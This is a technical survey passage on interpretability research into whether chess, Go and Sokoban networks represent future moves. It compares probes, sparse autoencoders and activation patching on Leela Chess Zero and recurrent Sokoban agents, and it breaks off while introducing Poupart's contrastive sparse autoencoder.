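# Sparse dictionary features that anticipate future board states in chess, Go and Sokoban networks

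## What does it mean for a feature to anticipate a future board?

The strongest chess and Go programs use neural networks that take in a board position and output a preferred move. These networks are trained to choose the current move, yet researchers have found information about later moves in the activations of several of them. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally for a given input. One way to find this information is to train a small model, called a probe, on activations labeled with the later move. A sparse autoencoder uses no labels. It breaks the activations into recurring components, called dictionary features, and researchers then check what each feature correlates with. Whether the two methods find the same thing depends on what counts as "information about the future", a phrase the literature uses for several things that are easy to confuse.

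### The networks

Leela Chess Zero is a free chess engine that volunteers modeled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. Its older networks are convolutional. Small filters slide over the 8×8 board, and each layer produces a stack of channels, each with one value per square. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) uses one of these networks. The network takes the current board and the seven boards before it as input. It outputs a policy (a probability for each move), the chances of a win, draw or loss, and an estimate of how many moves the game has left.

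Leela's newer networks use the transformer architecture of language models, with a vector of numbers for each of the 64 squares instead of for each word. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each square's vector take in information from any other. The score of a move depends only on the final vectors for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, called its target square. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a transformer with 15 layers, 768 numbers per square and 109 million parameters, after fine-tuning it to work without the past boards. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses the same fine-tuned network. BT4, a later release, has 1,024 numbers per square and 191 million parameters, according to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026).

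Go networks of the AlphaZero type are also convolutional. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes the open-source program KataGo, whose network grew during training to 20 blocks of layers with 256 channels each. Unlike AlphaZero, KataGo is also trained to predict the opponent's next reply and who will own each point of the board when the game ends. This training gives KataGo some knowledge of the future, so finding that knowledge with a probe or a dictionary would not be very surprising.

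Sokoban is a one-player puzzle in which the agent walks up, down, left or right through a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto target squares. It can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. The standard levels are 10×10 squares with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, and gains 10 for finishing the level.

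Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network on Sokoban to see whether it could learn to plan without a built-in planning mechanism. Their DRC(3,3) stacks three convolutional LSTM layers (convolutional layers with a memory that persists from one game step to the next) and runs the stack three times per game step. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of the test levels in the easiest set. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) for interpretability research. It has 1.29 million parameters, far fewer than Leela.

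### Search outside the network

In match play, AlphaZero, Leela and KataGo do not simply play the network's first choice. They wrap the network in Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and calls the network afresh on each new position it reaches. At a position $s$ the search follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$U(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

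Here $Q$ is the average outcome found so far after that move, $P$ is the network's policy probability, $N$ counts visits and $c$ is a constant. The search favors moves with good results or a high policy probability, and the second term shrinks as a move's own visits increase. The engine then plays the most visited move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero's search evaluated about 80,000 chess positions or 16,000 Go positions a second. This kind of look-ahead is explicit, because the program stores the future boards as separate entries in memory, which a programmer can print.

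A single pass through the network contains no such entries. The position goes in, a fixed number of layers transform it, and a policy comes out. Still, the network's training gives some reason to expect look-ahead inside it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that Leela's policy learns to match the share of visits that the search gave to each move. The search looks ahead to produce those shares, so a network that did a little of the same work internally would match them better.

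Chess networks can play well in a single pass. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested two Leela networks of nearly equal size by having each play its top-rated move without search. The transformer reached an Elo rating of 2374 and solved 93.5% of 10,000 puzzles, against 2096 and 82.1% for the convolutional network. You can't tell from playing strength alone whether a network is looking ahead or drawing on a very large stock of learned patterns, so researchers examine its activations. The Sokoban agent is a simpler case because it has no outside search, so any planning it does happens in its layers and memory.

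### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Most of the work described here examines activations one square at a time. In the transformer studied by Jenner and colleagues, each square has 768 activations after each layer. In a convolutional network, a square's activations are the values of all channels at that square. Each layer of DRC(3,3) keeps two memory arrays of 32 channels, giving 64 numbers per square, or 192 over the three layers.

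A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's activations. The researcher collects many activation vectors $x$, labels each one (say, by whether a rook will land on this square two moves later), and fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is high when the label is true and low when it is false. If the probe is accurate on new positions, then $x$ contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Researchers keep the probe simple because a more powerful one could take the positions of the pieces from the activations and work out the later move itself, and its success would then be little evidence about what the network computes. To check for this, they can train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Jenner and colleagues ran this check on a slightly richer, bilinear probe, which scores pairs of squares.

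Probes find only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations alone and tries to rebuild each one as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, give the standard form. An encoder computes the feature activities $f$, and a decoder turns them back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original vector:

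$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction, scaled to length one, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2 + \lambda \lVert f(x)\rVert_1\,\big]$$

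The first term penalises bad reconstruction (many versions, Poupart's among them, square it). The second adds up the feature activities, so that every active feature costs something, and $\lambda$ sets the price. A high $\lambda$ gives few active features and a rougher copy. The penalty has a known side effect: it pushes activities below the values that would reconstruct $x$ best. The top-k variant avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest feature activities for each input:

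$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

All other activities become zero, and the loss is only the reconstruction error. A transcoder has the same sparse middle stage but learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input. Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder on a transformer that predicts human chess moves and found many features for forks and pins that were most active on the squares involved.

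No term in either loss refers to moves. To learn whether a feature goes with a future move, the researcher has to compare its activity with labels after training, and for that the activity needs a cut-off. Karvonen and colleagues count a feature as on when it exceeds some fraction of the highest value it reaches in the data, and try fractions from 0 to 0.9. Two rates then describe the match. Precision is the share of firings for which the label is true. Recall is the share of true cases on which the feature fires. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

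$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a rook lands on h4 two moves later in 400 positions of a test set, and a feature fires on 100 positions, 80 of them among the 400. Its precision is 0.8, its recall 0.2 and its F1 0.32. The feature may still be a reliable sign of one particular pattern that ends in the rook move, because its F1 is low mainly due to the 320 positions it misses. F1 is also hard to interpret without the label's base rate. If a label is true half the time, a feature that is always on has an F1 of 0.67 but carries no information. Even a feature that matches a board label well may not anticipate a future board, since the label may describe the current one. The labels of Karvonen and colleagues, such as a knight on f3, are of this kind.

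### Three kinds of "future" feature

In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White starts by moving a knight to g6. Black's only answer is to take the knight with a pawn. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. Each move by one player is a ply, and the whole line is the puzzle's principal variation, the best play for both sides. The rook move is the third ply, and Jenner and colleagues call it the "third move", though a chess player would call it White's second.

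When the network receives the starting position, the knight has not moved and g6 is empty. Suppose a dictionary feature is active on h4 in this position, and that across many positions its activity on a square predicts that a rook will land there on the third ply. This is an anticipating feature, because the network computes it from the present board and it predicts a later event. Its horizon is three plies, the distance to that event.

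Now suppose another feature is active on g6, and that features of this kind are active wherever the network is about to put a piece. It predicts a future move, but a policy network must represent its next move somewhere in order to output it. In Leela's transformer, the final vectors at the move's source and target squares are where one would expect to find it. A next-move feature shows that the dictionary has captured the network's decision, but it is not evidence that the network represents anything beyond that decision.

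In the third case, the researcher plays the knight move and the pawn capture himself and feeds the resulting position to the network. A feature now fires on h4. Because the rook move is the next move in this position, the feature shows that the network recognises a mating pattern in the board it is given. A paper may still describe the feature as part of a plan, since the rook move lies in the future relative to the starting position. Poupart's contrastive sparse autoencoder takes similar input. It joins the activation for a starting position to the activation for a position further along a good or a bad continuation, and its loss separates what the two continuations share from what distinguishes them. Its features may describe continuations very well even if the network computes nothing about positions beyond the one it is given.

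Only the feature on h4 that fires before the knight has moved is anticipation in the full sense, and even there some cases are hard to classify. The opponent's reply, at a horizon of two plies, is hard because it often lands on the same square as the first move. In the example, the knight moves to g6 and the pawn captures it there. The first and second moves share a target square in 83% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues kept after filtering, so activity on that square could reflect White's own move or Black's reply. Third moves are easier to distinguish when they land on a different square.

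A feature can also predict a later move because it responds to something on the present board. For example, a feature that responds to an exposed king will be active before many checkmates. It has some predictive value at three plies, but it would fire just as well if a queen gave mate on another square. To find out how much of its predictive value can be attributed to anticipation, we can test how well it predicts a specific move and a specific square beyond what features of the present board already predict.

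In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues label each square with the direction in which the agent, or a box, will next leave it, however many steps away that is. A feature that matches the label could be right about the next step and wrong about everything later, so finding how far ahead it anticipates requires counting its matches separately for each number of steps. Because the agent has memory, its activations depend on earlier observations as well as the present one, as Leela's do when the network receives past boards, but none of those observations contains a later board.

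### Why prediction is not enough

An anticipating feature may correctly predict the rook move without influencing the choice of the knight move. The information could be a by-product of some other computation, and later layers may not use it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore rank a successful probe near the bottom of a scale of claims about a feature in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. They reserve the upper end for results that come from changing the feature and measuring what the network then does. They also warn that, on several common evaluations, sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones.

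The Sokoban agent shows how far prediction and use can come apart. Taufeeque and colleagues trained one probe for the direction in which the agent will leave each square and another for the direction in which a box will. They then altered the network's activations to change what each probe read. For a probe with weights $p$, the smallest change to an activation $h$ that lifts the probe's output to a chosen level $\alpha$ is

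$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)$$

The agent-direction probe had an F1 of 72.3 (on a scale of 100), but the agent's behaviour followed the change in only 7.1% of cases. The box-direction probe's F1 was a little higher, at 86.4, but behaviour followed the change about seven times as often, in 49.3% of cases. A weak effect is harder to interpret than a strong one because Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations at only one square, so the network still held contradictory information elsewhere, and large values of $\alpha$ made the agent act at random.

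Jenner and colleagues studied Leela with activation patching, a method that needs no probe. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered copy of it, then replaced the activation at one square in the original run with its counterpart from the altered run. If the correct first move becomes much less probable, that square held something the network needed. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. Excluding the altered square and the first move's target, the largest effect among the other squares averaged 0.55. This shows that the square matters, but not what its activation encodes.

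A dictionary feature could in principle answer both questions, because it has a direction $d_i$ that one can add or remove by itself. Changing the feature's activity from $f_i$ to $f_i'$ means replacing $x$ with

$$x' = x + (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i$$

In the chess example, switching off the feature for the rook on h4 should make the network less likely to move the knight to g6, because without the mate the move only loses the knight. Switching off an unrelated feature of the same strength should have a much smaller effect.

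A feature can pass this test without deciding the move. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", positions in which a readout from an intermediate layer gives the correct move but the final output gives a different one. In most of them, the network played a quiet move instead of a sacrifice or a check. Probes could still read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, and cutting the attention link that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square lowered the probability of the correct move, as it did in solved puzzles. The evidence that the network uses a feature is therefore a shift in the move's probability in the predicted direction, even if the network plays a different move. These positions also affect the choice of labels, because a feature for the third ply could match the principal variation but be unrelated to the game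 that follows the network's own move.

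## How far ahead can supervised probes read?

Supervised probes show how much information about later moves a network's activations hold, so their scores are a benchmark for dictionary features. Researchers have trained look-ahead probes on one of Leela's transformers and on several Sokoban networks, but the scores are not directly comparable. A chess probe picks one of 64 squares and is scored by the share of puzzles in which it picks the right one. A Sokoban probe classifies every square of the board at every time step and is scored by F1. The horizons also differ, because an opponent plays every second ply in chess, while the agent takes every step in Sokoban.

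### Chess puzzles with a single line of play

In an ordinary chess position, nobody can label the third move with confidence because it depends on the opponent's reply. Jenner and colleagues therefore looked for positions with a nearly forced reply. They started with 900,000 tactics puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with one winning first move and a principal variation of at least three plies. They filtered these using a much weaker network, Little Demon 2, which has 390,000 parameters.

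A puzzle stayed in the set only if the weak network gave each of the solver's moves at most 10% probability, since otherwise it might need no look-ahead. Leela had to give each of those moves at least 50%, because there is no reason to expect a network that misses the solution to represent it. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the third move didn't depend on a real choice by the opponent. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

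The accuracies below are for this selection of puzzles and may not hold for chess in general. The filters favor sacrifices, and they raise the share of puzzles in which the first two moves have the same target square from 47% to 83%. Jenner and colleagues found weaker results where the two squares differ, and they do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

### Reading the third move

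Jenner and colleagues based the probe's design on an attention head that they had already found to matter. Each layer of this transformer has 24 attention heads. A head computes a weight for each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, and that weight sets how much information one square takes from the other. When the researchers replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on an altered board, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger effect on the correct move than any other head. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. In the knight sacrifice described earlier, these squares are h4 and g6.

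The probe has the same form as this link. Let $h_y$ be the activations at square $y$ after some layer, and let $t_1$ and $t_3$ be the target squares of the first and third moves. The probe scores each square as a candidate for $t_3$ by combining its activations with those at $t_1$:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\big(h_y^\top U^\top V\, h_{t_1} + c\big)$$

$U$ and $V$ are learned matrices that each reduce 768 numbers to 32, $c$ is a learned offset, and the softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. A second probe of the same form then predicts the square the piece comes from. Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the other 30%. Accuracy on the move's target square mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12, although they describe this result as predicting the move.

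The probe also receives the first move's target square, which is available from Leela's own policy output, so it only has to predict, for example, where White's second move will land if the first lands on g6. For a single puzzle, the formula is a linear probe on $h_y$ whose weights, $U^\top V h_{t_1}$, depend on the activations at the first move's target. A dictionary feature has one fixed direction and reads one square at a time, so the 92% result doesn't show that some fixed direction marks "a piece will land here on the third ply", although such a direction may exist.

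On a copy of Leela with random weights, the same kind of probe reached 15%, compared with 1.6% for a blind guess among 64 squares. The probe alone is therefore very unlikely to explain the accuracy on the trained network. The control can't rule out that the probe partly relies on features of the present board, such as an exposed king, because a network with random weights doesn't compute them.

The interventions partly make up for this. Besides patching the third move's target square, Jenner and colleagues set the single L12H12 weight between the two target squares to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

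They also found 78 heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could carry information about what the rook would attack from its new square. To test this in puzzles with more than three plies, they blocked information flowing out of the third move's target square in the heads for the matching piece. They left the link back to the square the piece comes from intact, so that the network could still represent the move. The log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while the same cut at a random square, or in heads for other pieces, had little effect. This is fairly good evidence that the network uses the consequences of the third move as well as its location.

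The L12H12 result doesn't hold for every kind of puzzle. In puzzles where the first and second moves land on different squares, removing the head's other 4,095 weights did more damage than removing the one link.

### The fifth and seventh moves

Diogo Cruz extended these experiments to longer lines in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. He grouped puzzles by which moves share a target square and labeled each group with a string of digits. In the set 112, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another, as in the knight sacrifice. In 123, all three squares are different. Lines of five and seven plies are labeled the same way, so 11234 is a sacrifice followed by three moves to new squares.

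Cruz used bilinear probes like those of Jenner and colleagues and found that accuracy falls as the move gets further away. He plots the accuracies but doesn't tabulate them. On the puzzle set 12345, the probes read both players' moves well and generally did best after layer 13. The fourth move, which the opponent makes, was harder to read than the fifth, which the solver makes. Cruz suggests that the network may represent the opponent's moves less directly. The puzzles might also explain the difference, because the filters make only the opponent's first reply predictable, and the solver's fifth move can be the same whatever the opponent plays on the fourth.

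The seventh move seems to be close to the limit. On the set 1123456, the probe did only slightly better than the same probe on a network with random weights. This may understate what the network encodes. Cruz had just 2,200 puzzles with seven plies and had to split them into sets, while a probe of the size that Jenner and colleagues used has about 49,000 weights to fit. He also relaxed the filters for these puzzles. The weak network could give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and it no longer had to give the opponent's reply a high probability, so some of the seventh moves may not be forced. The experiment doesn't show whether the low accuracy comes from the network, the small training set or noisy labels.

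In activation patching, the fifth move's target square mattered a lot in the set 11223, moderately in 11234 and hardly at all in 11233. In 11223, the opponent's second reply lands on the square that the solver has just moved to, usually as a capture, and the solver then plays somewhere else. In 11233, the solver's fifth move lands on the square that the opponent has just moved to. Cruz saw the same order for the third move, with the largest effect in 112, then 123, then 122. L12H12 also carried information from the fifth move's target square to the first move's in some sets, including 11223. He concludes that the network probably applies one mechanism to a local pattern of squares, wherever in the line the pattern occurs. However, the order holds only partly for the seventh move, and the behavior of L12H12 in the set 12334 does not fit the hypothesis.

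Other heads mattered in other positions. L12H12 mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, and a neighboring head, L12H17, when it didn't. An average over all puzzles can hide these differences. For example, a dictionary feature might predict the third move very well in sacrifices that lead to mate but not activate anywhere else, so its recall over the whole puzzle set would be low.

Probes could decode the opponent's moves (the second and fourth), but patching the target square of either move had little effect in any puzzle set, unless that square was also the target of one of the solver's moves. Jenner and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the small effect at the second move: the opponent's reply is usually obvious in their puzzles, and suppressing the best reply does not make the first move any worse.

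### Lines that the network does not play

In the puzzles so far, the network's choice and the principal variation agree because the filters keep only puzzles that Leela solves. Cruz also looked for positions where Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and the second and third moves that follow in each line at least 70%. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles met these and some further conditions, such as no checkmate in the main line and no overlap between the important squares.

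Cruz then patched squares in one of the two lines. Patching the target square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This is expected if the network holds information about both lines and compares them. The evidence is weaker than for a single line, because the groups he plots contain 36 to 111 puzzles, and in at least half of the puzzles the two first moves were not really close in probability. He also found that L12H12 mostly attends to the squares of the principal variation, even in puzzles where Leela rates another move higher.

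Sandmann and colleagues studied such cases on a larger scale. In what they call forgotten puzzles, the right first move appears in an intermediate layer but not in the final output. To read a move from an intermediate layer, they switched off everything the later layers would add and passed the result to the network's output stage. They applied the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, and also required Leela to assign a probability above 50% to each of the solver's later moves once the earlier moves have been played. They compared the forgotten puzzles with 23,601 solved ones.

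In the solved puzzles, their probes read the third move with 90% accuracy, close to the original 92%. In the forgotten puzzles, accuracy reached at most 79%, but probes on a network with random weights also did worse on these puzzles, so part of the gap may come from the positions rather than from weaker look-ahead. Removing the L12H12 link, a single weight, still had a larger effect than removing the other 4,095 together in 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles. In one mate in two, removing it cut the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

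The correct move seems to get lost very late. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, it still ranked first after the last attention step, so only the final feed-forward step could have pushed it down. Sandmann and colleagues think the late layers favor safe moves. To test this, they added a fixed direction to the activations at layer 13 that makes the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, this change solved 519 more and lost 129 that the network had solved before. They also ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, and it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so the network is wrong by its own training objective.

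These results limit what one can conclude from a successful look-ahead probe. In a solved puzzle, the first move's target square can come from the network's own output. In a forgotten puzzle, the output usually gives a different square, so the researcher has to take the first move from the puzzle's solution. The probe then decodes what would follow a given move, for example that the rook will go to h4 if the knight goes to g6. Before calling the decoded line the network's plan, one also has to check that the network chooses the line's first move.

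### Labels for every square in Sokoban

Sokoban levels do not come with a principal variation, so researchers use the agent's later behavior as the label. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) gave each square two labels: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each label is one of four directions or "never", which means that no such step or push happens in the rest of the level. The labels can change with every step, and researchers can fill them in only after the agent finishes the level.

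Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps on an 8×8 board without the outer walls. Their probes are much smaller than the chess probes. One kind reads the 32 memory values of one layer at a single square and has 160 weights. The other reads a 3×3 patch and has 1,440. Most squares are labelled "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would have high accuracy. Bush and colleagues therefore use macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five labels.

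Probes trained on the network's memory did far better than control probes of the same kind trained on the raw board. The one-square control is easy to beat, since its only input is whether its square holds a wall, a box, a target or the agent. The comparison with 3×3 patches is more informative. The larger patch helped the control considerably but hardly helped the probes on the memory, which suggests that the memory at each square already contains the necessary information. Scores differed little between the three layers.

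When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions on whole boards, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In one level, the arrows first traced a short route that can't work, then switched to a longer one. In others, the path grew forward from a box or backward from a target. They interpret this as a search from both ends in parallel. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan changes and improves over time, but they found no sign that the network stores several complete plans with a value for each. They conclude, with low confidence, that it does not search in this sense.

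Taufeeque and colleagues adapted these labels for their DRC(3,3), which they trained on 10×10 boards for two billion steps. Their agent label is the direction in which the agent leaves the square, rather than the one it arrives from. Their probe reads the memory of all three layers, 192 values per square, while Bush and colleagues' one-square probe reads 32. They tested it on the hard levels, where a greedy agent fails, and left out the first five steps of each level because the plan is still forming. This setup produced the F1 scores of 86.4 for box directions and 72.3 for agent directions.

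Taufeeque and colleagues also measured the share of box moves that the box probe gets right at each distance, and it was still right for at least 90% of them 50 steps before they happened. The median solution in the easiest training set takes 30 steps, so in many levels the probe can in effect read the whole solution. However, only long levels have a box move 50 steps away, and the measure covers only moves that do happen, so unlike the F1, it does not penalize arrows on squares where no box ever moves.

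The plan also takes time to develop. The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, mostly in the first few steps of a level. The box probe had an F1 of 51.1 at the start of these cycles, compared with 68.1 at comparable moments in other levels. Its F1 rose by 0.96 points per step during a cycle and by 0.60 outside one. Letting the network run for a few extra steps before its first move had a similar effect and eliminated about 75% of the early cycles. How far ahead a probe can read in this network therefore depends on when it is applied, and an anticipating feature could look weak if most of the test data come from the first steps.

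Probes can also read distant moves from a network without memory. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet, a convolutional network with 3.07 million parameters that uses only the current board at each step. A box probe on all its layers together had an F1 of 84.5 and was right for about 80% of box moves 50 steps ahead. They used medium levels here, so the small difference from 86.4 is weak evidence about which network holds the better plan. The best probe on a single layer of the ResNet reached only 63.9, so different layers probably hold different parts of the plan. A probe on DRC(1,1), a smaller recurrent network with one layer that runs once per step, had an F1 of 72.3 and was noticeably worse at distant moves.

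### Changing the agent's route

Bush and colleagues steered their agent by adding a probe's weights to its activations. Taufeeque and colleagues, who worked at the same time, report that Bush's group did this on 200 handmade levels. They wanted a test that also works on hard levels, so they made the smallest-change edit described earlier and also set the probe's outputs for the other directions and for "never" to zero. They tried this in about 24,000 cases and counted how often the agent acted accordingly.

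The box probe's 49.3% average includes many pushes that would ruin the level. The agent tended to ignore such changes, for example when a box would be pressed against a wall but had to come away from it later. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore also report a best case, in which they try all three alternative directions for a box and count a success if at least one works without an obvious deadlock. The best case is 82.5% for the box probe and 20.7% for the agent probe. These higher numbers don't show a stronger effect, because the test is easier. Three independent attempts that each work 49.3% of the time would succeed at least once in 87% of cases.

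A probe for which box the agent will push next had an F1 of 74.2, slightly above the agent-direction probe, but intervening with it changed the agent's behavior in only 5.5% of cases. Intervening with the agent-direction probe can have some effect when nothing else decides the route. In a handmade level with two equally good routes, doing so at the first step was enough to determine which one the agent took. Taufeeque and colleagues infer that the network relies mainly on the box directions and uses the agent directions as a secondary guide. The box-direction probe is therefore the best supervised benchmark for dictionary features in this network.

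The table lists the main probe results. "Rest of level" means that the label covers all later steps until the level ends.

| Network | Source | Label | Horizon | Score | Control or causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela transformer, solved puzzles | Jenner and colleagues | Target square of the third move, given that of the first | 3 plies | 92% accuracy | Random weights: 15% |
| Leela transformer, forgotten puzzles | Sandmann and colleagues | Third move of the correct line | 3 plies | Up to 79% accuracy (solved puzzles: 90%) | Random weights: also lower than on solved puzzles |
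| Leela transformer, longer puzzles | Cruz | Target squares of later moves | Up to 7 plies | Falls with distance | Random weights: only slightly worse at 7 plies |
| DRC(3,3), 8×8 board | Bush and colleagues | Agent approach and box push directions | Rest of level | Macro F1 far above the control | Same probe on the raw board |
| DRC(3,3), 10×10 board | Taufeeque and colleagues | Box direction | Rest of level; at least 90% of box moves right at 50 steps | F1 86.4 | Behavior follows changes in 49.3% of cases; best case 82.5% |
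| DRC(3,3), 10×10 board | Taufeeque and colleagues | Agent direction | Rest of level | F1 72.3 | Behavior follows changes in 7.1% of cases; best case 20.7% |
| ResNet, 10×10 board | Taufeeque and colleagues | Box direction | Rest of level; about 80% of box moves right at 50 steps | F1 84.5 | Best single layer: F1 63.9 |

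## What do contrastive sparse autoencoders find in Leela's continuations?

Poupart's contrastive sparse autoencoder (CSAE) is meant to find components of Leela's activations that correspond to plans, without using future moves as labels. It builds on DeepMind research that began by applying a simpler kind of dictionary to AlphaZero's chess network.

### Two precursors in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used non-negative matrix factorisation, an older relative of the sparse autoencoder. AlphaZero's network has 256 activations per square after each of its 20 blocks, and none of them is negative. The method approximates the activations $Z$, with one row per square, as weighted sums of a few fixed patterns called factors:

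$$Z \approx \Omega F, \qquad \Omega \ge 0,\ F \ge 0$$

$F$ holds the factors, and $\Omega$ holds the strength of each factor on each square. McGrath and colleagues fitted 36 factors per block to 10,000 positions, 720 in all. The factorisation compresses 256 activations into 36 factors, unlike a typical sparse autoencoder.

Some factors tracked possible moves. Two of them followed the diagonal moves available to the player and to the opponent. In the first layer, these two covered moves of at most three squares, because a convolution passes information only between neighboring squares, so the network needs several blocks to compute a longer move. A factor in layer 3 counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Another seemed to mark good moves for the player, such as capturing an undefended queen.

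None of these factors fully anticipates a future board. The squares a piece can reach follow from the present position and the rules of chess. The factors for the opponent's moves mark every available move without singling out the one the opponent will choose, and the factor for good moves looks like a next-move feature. The interpretations are also tentative. McGrath and colleagues displayed the factors on 50 random positions and write that an interpretation is definitive only after a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input. They could not explain most of the factors in the later layers. In Leela's transformer, probes predict the third move most accurately in a late layer, so any similar representation in AlphaZero's network may well be among the unexplained factors.

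Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for "dynamic concepts", which are meant to explain a sequence of moves. They ran AlphaZero's tree search on a position and took the line that the search preferred and a line that it rated lower. They then fed the positions along both lines to the network and looked for a direction $v$ in one layer's activations that is higher all along the preferred line:

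$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

Here $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations for the positions $t$ plies into the preferred and lower-rated lines, respectively. Minimising the norm makes $v$ sparse. The zero vector satisfies the constraints as written, so a working version needs some margin. If the search chose a line because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. To narrow the solutions, Schut and colleagues also added lower-rated lines that branch off from the preferred line later.

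Schut and colleagues kept a resulting direction only if an earlier version of AlphaZero learned to find better moves by training on positions that exemplify it. This removed 97.6% of the directions. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could account for them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games. Four grandmasters studied puzzles based on the remaining directions. Afterwards, each chose AlphaZero's move in a larger share of new puzzles than before studying, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each grandmaster saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in total, so the individual gains are uncertain.

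This is some evidence that the directions capture something coherent about good play. However, Schut and colleagues always compare $v$ on positions from further along the two lines. If a direction represents control of space, the network only has to recognize that White controls more space in the position it receives, without having predicted this several plies earlier. The search also labels every line as preferred or not, so a dynamic concept is closer to a supervised probe than to a dictionary feature. Poupart kept the comparison between good and poor lines but trained a whole dictionary on it.

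### Sampling the continuations

Poupart studied a convolutional Leela network with 256 activations per square. His paper includes four versions of a 10-layer network, which he names by their Elo ratings. The dictionaries he released, lczero-planning's *saes*, are in a folder named "lc0-10-4238", which suggests that he used the strongest version.

For each starting position $s_0$, Poupart samples an "optimal" continuation and some "suboptimal" ones. He does not run a full tree search for this. Instead, he scores each move $a$ in a position $s$ by

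$$U(s,a) = \alpha\, V(s+a) + \beta\, M(s+a) + \gamma\, P(s,a)$$

$V$ is the network's evaluation of the position after the move, $M$ is an adjustment based on its estimate of how long the game will last, and $P$ is the policy probability. The formula contains no visit counts, so the network only has to evaluate each candidate move once. The optimal continuation follows the highest-scoring moves. For a suboptimal continuation, Poupart excludes the optimal move and samples from the others according to their scores. His diagrams show continuations of three plies.

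To choose the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, he tested different versions of the rule in matches against the policy's first choice. None of the eight versions he lists was clearly better than the policy, with average scores ranging from −0.55 to −0.05. Calling these continuations "optimal" is therefore a weaker claim than in the study of AlphaZero, where a deep search selected the line. In the suboptimal continuations, if the rule excludes the best move at every step, both players make mistakes, and the opponent's mistakes may leave the first player better off than in the optimal line.

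The autoencoder does not receive the later position alone. If $h(s)$ is the activation vector of one square in position $s$, Poupart joins the vector from the starting position to the one from $t$ plies later:

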